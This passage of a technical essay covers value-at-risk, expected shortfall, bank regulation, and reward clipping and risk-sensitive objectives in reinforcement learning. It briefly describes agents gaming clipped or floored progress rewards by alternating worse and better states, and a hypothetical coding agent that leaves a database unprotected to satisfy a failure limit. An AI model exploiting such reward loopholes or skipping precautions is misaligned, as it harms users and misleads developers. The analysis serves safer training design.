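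If the first disaster ends C's use, C also stops earning points. On average, it would complete about 32 ordinary runs before the disaster and earn about 388 points, less than half the points it would lose in the disaster.

### An investor with a limit on VaR

In finance, the disaster allowance appears as a theorem. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who must keep the probability of a large loss below a set level. The investor starts with wealth $W_0$, trades stocks and a bond until a final date $T$, and maximises the expected utility of final wealth, $E[u(W_T)]$. More money is always better, but each extra unit adds less utility as wealth grows. The risk limit is

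$$P(W_T \ge F) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

so final wealth may fall below the minimum $F$ with probability at most $\alpha$. This is the same as a limit on VaR. If $\alpha = 0$, the investor must stay at or above $F$ whatever happens, and if $\alpha = 1$, there is no limit.

In the model, the future is a set of possible states of the economy, and the investor can buy any pattern of wealth across them. Let $\xi$ be today's price of one unit of money in a given state, divided by the probability of that state. This ratio is highest in the worst states, when stocks have fallen and money is scarce. An investor without a limit buys $I(y\xi)$ in each state, and so buys less wealth where $\xi$ is higher. Here $I$ is the inverse of marginal utility, and $y$ is set so that the total cost equals $W_0$.

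Under the VaR limit, the best policy is

$$W_T = \begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi < \underline{\xi},\\ F & \text{if } \underline{\xi} \le \xi < \bar{\xi},\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi \ge \bar{\xi}, \end{cases}$$

where $\underline{\xi}$ is the price at which $I(y\xi)$ equals $F$, and states more expensive than $\bar{\xi}$ have a total probability of exactly $\alpha$. In the middle states, the investor tops wealth up to $F$. In the worst states, they do not. The limit counts only the probability of falling short, so avoiding a shortfall in a mild downturn helps as much as avoiding one in an equally likely crash, and it costs less. The worst states are therefore the ones to leave unprotected, whatever the investor's wealth or taste for risk.

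The losses in those states also grow. To pay for protection in the middle states, the investor must buy less wealth in every other state, which means a higher $y$ in the formula. In a crash, the investor therefore ends up with less money than if they had followed no risk limit.

Basak and Shapiro trace the problem to a limit on the probability of a loss regardless of its size. Their alternative limits the expected loss, measured at today's prices:

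$$E[\xi \max(F - W_T, 0)] \le \varepsilon .$$

Every unit of shortfall now uses up some of the limit. Full protection in the worst states is expensive, so the investor still accepts losses there, but buys partial protection and ends up with more in those states than an investor without a limit.

The table applies their formulas to the numbers in their illustrations. The investor has logarithmic utility, starts with wealth of 1 and invests for one year, with $F = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The interest rate is 5%, and the market price of risk (the extra return per unit of volatility) is 0.4. The middle column shows final wealth in a state just inside the worst 1%.

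| Risk limit | Wealth at the edge of the worst 1% | Wealth in good states, compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | – |
| VaR | 0.40 | −10.7% |
| Expected loss | 0.74 | −11.3% |
| Never below $F$ | 0.90 | −13.0% |

In a very slightly better state, the investor with the VaR limit would have 0.90 instead of 0.40. This jump affects their trading before the final date. If the economy is heading towards the edge of the worst states, they can hold more stock than an investor without a limit, because a recovery would bring them back to $F$. In this model, the expected-loss limit never leads to this extra risk.

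Across many realistic settings in the paper, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% larger under a VaR limit than under no limit, but two to ten times as large as under an expected-loss limit. Most of the gap between the two limits therefore comes from the protection that the expected-loss limit adds. The VaR limit itself makes crashes only slightly worse, although the paper's abstract and conclusion stress the damage it does.

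The result depends on strong assumptions. The investor can trade continuously and without costs in a market where every risk has a price. Stock prices never jump, and the investor knows how they behave. The limit applies once, at a final date, although Basak and Shapiro say the policy keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly. Their result that average losses grow in the worst states also assumes a standard form of utility, a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk.

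*Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the problem is smaller when prices can jump, because the investor moves towards full protection. But an investor who underestimates the jumps fails to meet the VaR limit. Findings also differ on how VaR limits affect markets. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with these limits make falling markets more volatile, whereas Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that such investors tend to reduce volatility, with some undesirable exceptions.

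An AI agent may have to choose between precautions. Consider a coding agent with a 3% chance of a formatting error and a separate 3% chance of deleting a database. A check that prevents the formatting error lowers the agent's score by 1 point per run, and a backup that prevents the deletion lowers it by 4. If the agent must keep its failure rate below 5%, either precaution is enough, so it scores highest by running only the check and leaving the database unprotected. If the backup lowered the score less than the check did, the agent would choose the backup instead. The investor's result therefore carries over only where preventing the worst outcomes lowers the score most and the failure limit lets the agent skip those precautions.

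### When VaR penalises diversification

Maximising VaR can also discourage people from spreading their risks, because VaR lacks sub-additivity, as agent C's pair of tasks showed. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists sub-additivity as one of four properties that a sound risk measure should have.

A bank has 100 to lend. It can lend everything to one borrower, or 50 each to two borrowers whose defaults are independent. Each borrower pays 5% interest but has a 4% chance of defaulting, in which case the bank loses the whole loan and its interest.

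| Score | One loan of 100 | Two loans of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 4% | 0.16% |
| Chance of any default | 4% | 7.84% |
| VaR at 5% | 5 | −47.5 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 5 | 3.34 |
| CVaR at 5% | −79 | −49.2 |

The single loan has a default risk below 5%, so its VaR is the interest. With two loans, the chance of at least one default is above 5%, so the VaR is the return after one default. The single loan therefore looks safer under VaR, although it is 25 times as likely to lose everything. It also scores better on the trimmed mean, for the same reason. Splitting the money makes defaults smaller but more frequent, so they no longer all fit within the ignored tail. The two loans score better on CVaR.

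Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. McNeil (2002) gives what he calls a realistic example from credit portfolios and warns that choosing a portfolio by its VaR can have nonsensical consequences. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, find from theory and simulations that VaR is sub-additive in most practical applications, and conclude that sub-additivity alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure.

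Both claims can be true, because the failure depends on the shape of the losses. It occurs in the loan example because each default is rare and large, with a probability just below the VaR level. A portfolio of many shares whose prices move a little every day lacks these rare, large losses. Disasters in agent runs resemble defaults more closely, so a developer can't rely on the more reassuring result without checking how the losses are distributed.

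### From VaR to expected shortfall in bank regulation

Banking supervisors decided to change their risk measure after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banks' capital for trading risks was too small to absorb their losses. The rules had let large banks calculate this capital from their own VaR models. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed in its consultation paper *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) to replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall (CVaR) at 97.5%. Capital would then depend on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases instead of the loss at the edge of the worst 1%.

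The committee's main reason was that VaR doesn't capture the losses beyond its threshold. It also found that the old VaR calculation had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", as the allowance argument predicts.

The move from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall was meant to capture a broadly similar level of risk overall. The two measures are nearly equal for losses that follow a bell curve, at 2.33 standard deviations for VaR and 2.34 for expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is higher when the tails are heavier, by about 11% for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed losses.

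The committee also expected more stable results and "often less sensitivity to extreme outlier observations". The lower sensitivity is surprising, because an average over the tail rises with its largest loss. In a record of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is about six days. If the worst day's loss grows by 1,000, expected shortfall rises by about 167, while VaR at 99% stays the same. Expected shortfall is meant to respond this way when the loss is real.

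Changing the measure doesn't help if the data contain no bad periods. The committee therefore also required banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of severe market stress. Under its proposal, banks would search for the worst 12 months in a record going back to at least 2005.

The main practical objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to backtest, which means comparing a model's past predictions with what then happened. VaR at 99% is easy to check, because losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, or two or three times in 250. Expected shortfall is an average over rare days, so no single day shows whether the prediction was right. In a later version of the paper on sub-additivity, Daníelsson and his co-authors say banks still prefer VaR because it needs less data, is easier to backtest and is sometimes easier to calculate. The regulators proposed using expected shortfall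 to set capital but keeping VaR for backtesting. *In-depth introduction*, an article on expected shortfall from the trade publication Risk.net, notes that some found this odd but that quantitative analysts might have a solution.

Expected shortfall can be tested directly from its definition. The test counts a day's loss in full if it exceeds the predicted 97.5% VaR, and counts every other day as 0. If the predictions are right and losses have a continuous distribution, these values average 2.5% of the expected shortfall, so over 250 days with a constant prediction they should add up to about 6.25 times the expected shortfall. A much larger sum means that the model underestimates how often large losses occur or how large they are. A VaR test can detect only the first error. The sum is noisier than a simple count of large losses, because one huge loss can dominate it, so testing expected shortfall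 still takes more data than testing VaR.

Banks have been slow to move from VaR to expected shortfall. The European Union's version of the trading rules is due to apply from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to soften capital rules for banks facing global rivals* (2026), and the European Commission has proposed to offset the higher capital costs for three years. The UK expects to apply the standardised rules from 2027 and the rules for banks' own models from 2028, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The US published a new proposal in March 2026. Risk managers expect only a limited number of trading desks to use their own models even after further reform, according to Wilkes's *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026). The regulation shows that supervisors accepted the argument against VaR, but it provides little evidence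 so far that expected shortfall changes how banks behave.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Philosophers discuss a more general form of trimming. They ask whether a reasonable person may treat very small probabilities as zero, no matter what is at stake. The classic argument for doing so is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2^n$ if this takes $n$ tosses. The expected payment is

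$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite. A person who maximises expected value should give up any finite amount to play, although the game pays 16 or less about 94% of the time. If money loses value as people get richer, we can restate the prizes in units of value and the problem returns, unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

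The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected value when offered a tiny chance of an enormous payoff will needlessly end up poor. He proposes that they treat very improbable outcomes as if they could not happen. An agent that maximises its plain average return has a similar weakness, because it may do badly in nearly all its runs for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

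The simplest version of this rule drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The result then depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. With a threshold of 0.01%, the rule keeps a 3% chance of disaster if we list it as one event, but drops all of it if we list it as a thousand different disasters with a probability of 0.003% each.

Petra Kosonen's *tail discounting* avoids this problem by ignoring a small fraction of the total probability at each end of the distribution, as a trimmed mean does. Listing the disasters separately changes nothing, because together they still fill the worst 3%. But philosophers usually consider much smaller fractions. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in ten thousand. With that fraction removed at each end, the St Petersburg game is worth about 13.4, while its 5% trimmed mean is about 4.8. A 5% trim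 ignores 500 times as much probability as Buffon's threshold, so the philosophical case for ignoring tiny chances does little to support ignoring a 3% risk of disaster.

Even a very low probability threshold leads to neglected disasters. The chance of a fatal crash on a single car journey is far below one in ten thousand, so a driver who ignored such chances would see no safety reason to wear a seat belt. Similarly, under a trimmed mean, no loss with a probability below the threshold is large enough to justify even the smallest precaution.

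Ignoring small risks is harder to defend when an agent runs many times. If a developer runs an agent 20,000 times with an independent one-in-20,000 risk of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, yet someone who judges each run separately ignores the risk every time. A defender can reply that the threshold should apply to the whole plan, here the total over all 20,000 runs. This works for the developer, but it leaves open which runs count as one plan. The plan could cover one customer's runs, one copy of the agent or every copy in use, and a risk may fall below the threshold for one of these and above it for another. The plain mean avoids this problem because the expected total is always the sum of the expected returns.

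Maximising a trimmed mean can also lead a decision-maker to reverse their own plan when a choice comes in stages. Suppose they use a 5% trimmed mean, and a coin toss determines whether they will face a choice. On tails they receive 10. On heads they choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 11 but has an 8% chance of losing 1,000. Before the toss, planning to gamble carries a 4% chance of the loss, which trimming removes, so the plan scores 10.46. After heads, the chance is 8%, and the gamble scores about −23. A decision-maker who started with the safe plan would therefore pay a small fee to switch to the gamble and, after heads, another to switch back. They would receive 10 either way, minus one fee on tails or both on heads.

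One could instead ignore only improbable gains and count all improbable losses in full. This avoids neglecting disasters, but it leaves the St Petersburg problem in reverse. If losses have no limit, a stranger could threaten one so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify paying whatever the stranger demanded.

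## Training experiments with clipped and compressed rewards

Researchers usually clip rewards during training to keep learning stable, not to limit the effect of lucky results or ignore disasters. Clipping still changes the agent's goal. The early experiments, from 2015 to 2019, used Atari video games. Their agents are long outdated, but the experiments show in detail how clipping changes behaviour.

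### Clipping in Atari games

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues presented DQN, a single algorithm for playing a variety of Atari games with the same tuning choices. Reward sizes differ widely between these games. No reward in Pong is larger than 1 point, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger changes to the neural network, so a learning rate that suits one game can ruin training in another. They therefore clipped every reward to [−1, 1]. They also clipped the temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's current estimate of an action's value and the new estimate it is learning from.

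In most Atari games, rewards are rare and larger than 1 point. Clipping turns each gain into +1 and each loss into −1. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), the agent then maximises how often it gets a reward rather than how much it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, clipping makes two 25-point pellets count for more than one 1,600-point ghost.

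Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted stable learning without this change of goal. Their method, Pop-Art, rescales the values that the network learns from. If $Y$ is such a value, the network learns $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. To get a prediction in real points, the algorithm reverses the scaling:

$$f(x) = \sigma\,(w \cdot h(x) + b) + \mu ,$$

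where $h(x)$ is the output of the network's earlier layers, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights of its last layer. Each new value changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which would shift all predictions at once. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'} .$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ grows from 10 to 100. A last-layer output of 0.5 used to give a prediction of 5 points and would now give 50. Pop-Art divides $w$ and $b$ by 10, so the output becomes 0.05 and the prediction stays at 5.

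The algorithm updates the scale before it learns from the new value, so a huge reward can't destabilize the network. If the newest value has weight $\beta$ in the running estimates, the rescaled value has a magnitude of at most $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$. Unlike clipping, this method scales all rewards alike, so a reward of 1,600 remains 64 times as large as a reward of 25, and the best policy stays the same.

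Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on a task with rare, very large numbers. A small network had to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. The numbers were between 0 and 1,023, except for every thousandth example, which was 65,535. With ordinary training, the steps had to be so small to cope with the large number that the network barely improved on the others. With Pop-Art, the steps could be ten times as large, and the network made much smaller errors. However, the large number always came with the same recognisable input, so the network could learn to predict it, unlike a disaster that occurs at random.

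They then trained three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. One clipped rewards and errors as usual, one clipped neither, and one replaced clipping with Pop-Art. They recorded the size of the gradient, which determines how much one update changes the network's weights. Across 95% of the games, its typical size varied by a factor of almost ten thousand with clipping and more than a million with neither clipping nor Pop-Art. With Pop-Art, it stayed roughly between 1 and 20. No single learning rate could have worked across the games for the version with neither.

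The change in goal showed in how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art also did much better than clipping in Centipede and Gopher, but much worse in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the valuable mothership to reach the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to both agents discounting later rewards so strongly that they planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

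Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. Its median improvement over clipping was 0.4% and its mean improvement was 34%, so most of the average gain must come from a minority of games with very large improvements.

Clipping causes a further problem when one network learns many games together. It equalises the size of single rewards, but a game that gives rewards often still produces larger returns and dominates training. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on 57 games, using a separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each. Its median score was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards, where 100% is average human performance. The same agent without PopArt, called IMPALA, scored about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it.

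The paper's table of final tests lists slightly different scores for the unclipped PopArt agent, 107.0% or 93.7% depending on how the test games began. The clipped agent scored 110.7% and 101.5% in the same tests. Clipping still had a small advantage, but most of the stability came from rescaling.

### Small losses and large gains in Pitfall

In Pitfall, the player searches 255 rooms for 32 treasures. Each treasure is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, and the many mishaps on the way can subtract as little as 1 point. If a route to a 2,000-point treasure involves 30 losses of 1 point, it earns 1,970 points in the game but 1 − 30 = −29 after clipping, so an agent that stands still gets a higher clipped score.

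Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues ran into this problem in *Go-Explore* (2019). Their algorithm first explores the game and stores good routes, then trains a neural network to follow such routes reliably. They report that in Pitfall, clipping gave avoiding losses so much weight in the second stage that learning became "nearly impossible". They instead multiplied every reward by 0.001, which keeps losses and gains in proportion and gives the example route a total reward of 1.97. With scaling, their agents averaged 59,494 points over ten training runs, compared with 47,821 for a human expert.

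They don't give scores for clipped agents alongside this explanation, so the size of the effect is unknown. Clipping can't be the only reason earlier algorithms failed at Pitfall, typically by standing still or pacing near the start. Pop-Art uses the true rewards, yet it scored −3 in the list of earlier results that Ecoffet and colleagues compiled. An agent that never finds a treasure learns only from its losses, whether or not those losses are clipped.

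### A shortcut with a rare disaster

Clipping made agents too cautious in Pitfall because the gains exceeded the bounds and the common losses did not. When the losses exceed the bounds, the effect is reversed. Suppose an agent can take a safe route that pays 1, or a shortcut. In 97% of runs the shortcut pays two separate rewards of 1, and in the other 3% it brings a single loss of 1,000. The true averages are 1 for the safe route and

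$$0.97 \cdot 2 - 0.03 \cdot 1{,}000 = -28.06$$

for the shortcut. If the algorithm clips each reward to [−1, 1], the safe route is still worth 1, but the shortcut is worth

$$0.97 \cdot 2 - 0.03 \cdot 1 = 1.91 .$$

A well-trained agent will take the shortcut, and more training won't correct this. The shortcut scores higher as long as fewer than a third of attempts end in disaster, however large the loss.

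DQN also clips the temporal-difference error, and this alone is enough to cause the same mistake. Suppose the rewards keep their true size, but errors are clipped to between -1 and 1. If the current estimate for the shortcut is $q$, each successful attempt contributes an error of $2 - q$, and each disaster contributes -1 instead of about -1,000. These errors cancel on average when $0.97(2-q) = 0.03$, which gives an estimate of 1.97. A developer who removes the clip on rewards therefore also has to check for one on errors, which often appears in code as the Huber loss, a robust alternative to squared error.

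### Compressing values instead of clipping them

A gentler method shrinks large values without making them all equal. Pohlen and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, apply the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. A value of 10 becomes 2.4 and a value of 1,000 becomes 40.6, with losses shrinking in the same way. The network learns compressed values. To compute a new one, the algorithm expands its estimate for the next state back to real points, adds the reward and compresses the sum. Small losses and large gains can then coexist in one game. In the list by Ecoffet and colleagues, this agent averages 3,997 points on Pitfall, although it also learned from human demonstrations.

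Compression never changes the order of two fixed values, since $h(z)$ always rises with $z$. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in an environment without chance, the method converges to compressed versions of the correct values, so the best policy stays the same. This result no longer holds when outcomes are random, because the algorithm averages compressed values instead of compressing the average. For example, a guaranteed 10 points compresses to 2.4, while a 2% chance of 1,000 points averages only 0.8 after compression. The agent picks the guaranteed 10 points, even though the gamble is worth 20 on average.

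The same thing happens with losses. The table gives the value of each route in the shortcut example and the disaster probability below which an agent would prefer the shortcut. It assumes no discounting and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| What the agent learns from | Safe route | Shortcut | Prefers shortcut if disasters are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | −28.06 | 0.1% |
| Rewards multiplied by 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.028 | 0.1% |
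| Compressed values | 0.42 | −0.49 | 0.8% |
| Rewards clipped to [−1, 1] | 1 | 1.91 | 33% |
| True rewards, errors clipped to [−1, 1] | 1 | 1.97 | 50% |

With compression, the agent avoids the shortcut when the risk is 3%. At a 0.5% risk, it would take the shortcut, even though doing so would still lose 3 points on average. Compression is much safer than clipping here, but it leads the agent to accept about eight times as much risk as the true rewards justify.

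### Limiting a penalty in robot control

Limiting large penalties can also make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tests this in simulation on a two-link pendulum called Pendubot and a Franka robot arm. The reward included a speed penalty that became enormous in rare moments of fast movement. The table shows the longest time each robot stayed in its target state.

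| Speed penalty | Pendubot | Franka |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 s | 14.58 s |
| Full | 0.018 s | 0.008 s |
| Limited to 4 | 5.72 s | 9.46 s |

The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict future returns, and measures the critic's accuracy by squared error. A few moments of fast motion accounted for most of this error. On Pendubot, limiting the penalty reduced the critic's mean squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000.

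Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large enough to show that an extreme penalty can prevent an agent from learning anything, including how to avoid the penalty. The test measured time in the target state, not damage from high speed, so it doesn't show that the limit was harmless. The best results came with no speed penalty, so the robots didn't need it as a training aid on these tasks. A developer whose penalty represents real damage would do better to rescale it, as Pop-Art does, than to clip it.

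### Floors in language-model training

Developers now use similar limits when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, train models to answer questions about long documents and to quote the passages they rely on. A separate, fixed model scores each quotation $s$ by how much the document helps to predict it:

$$r = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid \text{question, document})}{L(s)} .$$

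Here $L$ is the average prediction error per token (a word or part of a word), first with the question and document and then without them. The reward can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If a stock phrase has an error of 0.05 on its own and 0.5 with the document, its reward is −9, mostly because the formula divides by a very small number.

When Yu and colleagues set a floor of −1 on this reward, the score on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, rose from 36.23 to 36.98. Chance could explain the whole gain, because in three tests with different random seeds, one model trained without the floor scored between 35.79 and 37.77. The tasks also contain no disasters, since a wrong answer only loses a mark. The extreme values came from the reward formula, much like the measurement errors that statisticians designed robust methods to handle.

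*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) also uses a floor, but on a bonus. Correct answers that score above average on a measure of their reasoning earn extra reward, and those that score below average lose nothing because the bonus has a floor of 0. This floor doesn't hide harm, since the model still gets its ordinary reward for being right or wrong.

Floors are riskier when the reward is the change in some measure of progress from one step to the next. Going backwards and then forwards again should earn nothing overall, but with a floor at 0, the agent loses no reward for the step backwards and still earns some for the step forwards. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes how an agent can then collect unlimited reward without improving, by alternating between a worse and a better state.

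A symmetric clip can create the same loophole. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on tasks such as household chores in a text-based simulation and online shopping. Another language model labels which task requirements each step fulfils, breaks or repairs. The method uses these labels to compute a progress score between 0 and 1. For each step, the agent receives the change in this score as a reward, clipped to [−0.3, 0.3] in most configurations.

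Suppose an agent breaks a result and its progress falls by 0.6 in one step. It then repairs the result in two steps that each add 0.3. The agent is back where it started, but its rewards are

$$-0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.3 .$$

Without clipping, they would sum to 0. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that their clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But their method keeps a separate reward for completing the task, which gives an agent less reason to waste steps.

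The clip also reduces the penalty for irreversible damage. An agent that permanently destroys 0.6 of its progress loses 0.3 in this part of the reward, the same as for a setback of 0.3.

### Comparing runs within a group

Many algorithms for training language models, such as GRPO, let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. Each run gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s} ,$$

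where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the group. Training makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ limits the effect of a disaster even without clipping, because the disaster itself raises $s$. In a group of eight runs, no run can be more than $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, standard deviations below the mean. A loss of 1,000 and a loss of a million therefore get almost the same advantage.

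This is enough to make training favour the shortcut. Suppose that in each group of eight runs, four take the safe route and four take the shortcut. In 89% of groups there is no disaster, and each shortcut run gets an advantage of +1. Most of the other groups have one disaster, and their four shortcut runs average about −0.38. Over all groups, the average advantage is +0.84 for the shortcut and −0.84 for the safe route. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by $s$, the shortcut averages −14.53 and training discourages it. Pop-Art avoids this problem because its scale changes slowly and applies to good and bad runs alike, whereas GRPO computes a new scale for every group.

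Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the difference. Chen and colleagues list published results for GiGPO, a related algorithm, with and without this division. On the household tasks, a small model succeeded in 86.7% of runs with the division and 86.1% without it. These tasks mainly reward success and score failures at roughly 0, so no run can score much worse than an ordinary failure.

Trimming each group would hide disasters more completely. If the algorithm dropped the best and worst of the eight runs, a disaster would remain only in the roughly 0.5% of groups that had two or more. Using the group's median instead of its mean is less drastic, provided the algorithm only subtracts it from each run's score, because the run that lost 1,000 still counts at full size.

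Some developers drop certain failed runs from training. DAPO, a 2025 algorithm that Yu and colleagues use for LongR, has an option to ignore answers that hit the length limit. Training for DeepSWE, a coding agent from the same year, excluded runs that timed out or reached the maximum number of steps. This is reasonable because such a run may have been on the right track, and penalizing it would then discourage a good approach. But an agent can also reach a limit because it is stuck in a loop of harmful actions, and the rule then excludes the run that it is most important to penalize.

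None of the training experiments described here deliberately included rare disasters and then compared how often agents caused them with and without clipping, trimming or dropped runs. The Atari and language-model studies measured average scores or success rates, and the extreme rewards in Zhuang and Sui's experiments were only noise. The argument that clipping can teach an agent to accept disasters therefore depends on calculations like the shortcut example. That calculation is exact for the rewards it assumes, but it can't show how often real tasks contain such a shortcut or how often an agent would find it during training.

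## Training experiments with objectives that weight the worst runs

Clipping can hide disasters from a training algorithm. To give disasters more weight, some researchers train agents to maximise CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. They usually test these agents on tasks where a tempting option sometimes causes a large loss, so the experiments show whether the agents learn to avoid it.

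### Learning from the worst runs

Most of these methods use policy gradients. An agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each situation, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in its neural network. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm runs the agent many times and makes the actions from good runs more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a version for CVaR. At each training step, their algorithm

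1. runs the current agent $N$ times;
2. sorts the returns and takes the one at position $\alpha N$ from the bottom (rounded up) as its estimate $v$ of the VaR;
3. discards every run that returned more than $v$;
4. calculates a gradient $g$ from the remaining runs and moves $\theta$ a small step along it.

The gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le v}(R_i - v)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

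where $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the situation and the action at step $t$ of run $i$. The inner sum is the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. Since $R_i - v$ is never positive, the algorithm only ever makes the actions of bad runs less likely, and it does so more strongly the worse the run was.

Subtracting $v$ is essential. Suppose the worst runs returned 2, 4 and 5, so that $v = 5$. The three runs get weights of −3, −1 and 0. Without the subtraction they would get 2, 4 and 5, and the algorithm would make the actions of the worst runs more likely. An ordinary policy gradient allows any constant here, but CVaR requires the VaR, because a change in the policy also changes which runs count as the worst. If $f_\theta$ is the density of the returns, then CVaR is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v} z f_\theta(z)\,dz$, and its derivative includes a term for the moving boundary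 $v$. The probability below $v$ always equals $\alpha$, so

$$f_\theta(v)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta} = -\int_{-\infty}^{v}\frac{\partial f_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\,dz .$$

Substituting this into the boundary term gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v}(z-v)\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\,dz ,$$

which the algorithm estimates from its runs.

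At $\alpha = 0.05$ the method discards 95% of the runs, so only 20 out of 400 are left to learn from, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ only four. An average over so few runs is noisy. Tamar and colleagues reduce the noise with importance sampling, which produces bad runs more often than they would naturally occur and gives each one less weight to compensate.

### Blindness to success

The derivation also assumes that returns vary continuously. Suppose 30% of runs early in training end with the lowest return, −32. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the estimate $v$ is also −32. The algorithm discards every better run, and every run it keeps has $R_i - v = 0$, so the gradient is exactly 0 and the agent stops learning.

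Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this flat stretch of equally bad returns a tail barrier. If it covers a fraction $\beta$ of runs, with $\beta > \alpha$, the probability that the agent escapes within $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2} .$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 25\%$ and 400 runs per step, the chance of escaping within a million steps is at most about one in 80 million. More runs per step lower this bound further, because a larger sample reproduces the flat tail more accurately. Some of the discarded runs may have succeeded through good decisions, but the algorithm never learns from them, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

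They demonstrated it in the Guarded Maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short route passes a guard post. A guard is there with probability 20%, and the agent then loses a random number of points, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. The average loss to the guard is therefore only 6.4 points per crossing, and the short route has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the agent loses about 76 points to the guard on average. Even with the reward for reaching the target, the short route's average return in those crossings, its CVaR, is below −60. An agent that avoids the guard post and never reaches the target loses only 32, and the long route around the guard has the best CVaR.

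Each agent trained for 250 steps, with 400 runs per step and $\alpha = 5\%$. The risk-neutral agent learned the short route, as it should. The standard CVaR agent learned neither route. At some steps it took the long route in up to half of the runs, but these runs were never among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them all. At most steps, every run the algorithm kept had a return of −32.

Greenberg and colleagues' solution has two parts. Training starts with all runs, and a schedule steadily lowers the fraction kept to 5% over the first 80% of training. A sampler also learns which conditions lead to bad returns and produces them more often. They weight the runs to correct for this, so if the sampler doubles the guard's presence from 20% to 40%, each guarded run gets a weight of 1/2. To keep training stable, they limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so conditions that the sampler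 makes more than five times as common count for more than their real share.

The agent learned the long route only when trained with both the schedule and the sampler. With the schedule alone, it settled on the short route because it was nearly risk-neutral early in training. With the sampler alone, it still did not learn from its successful runs.

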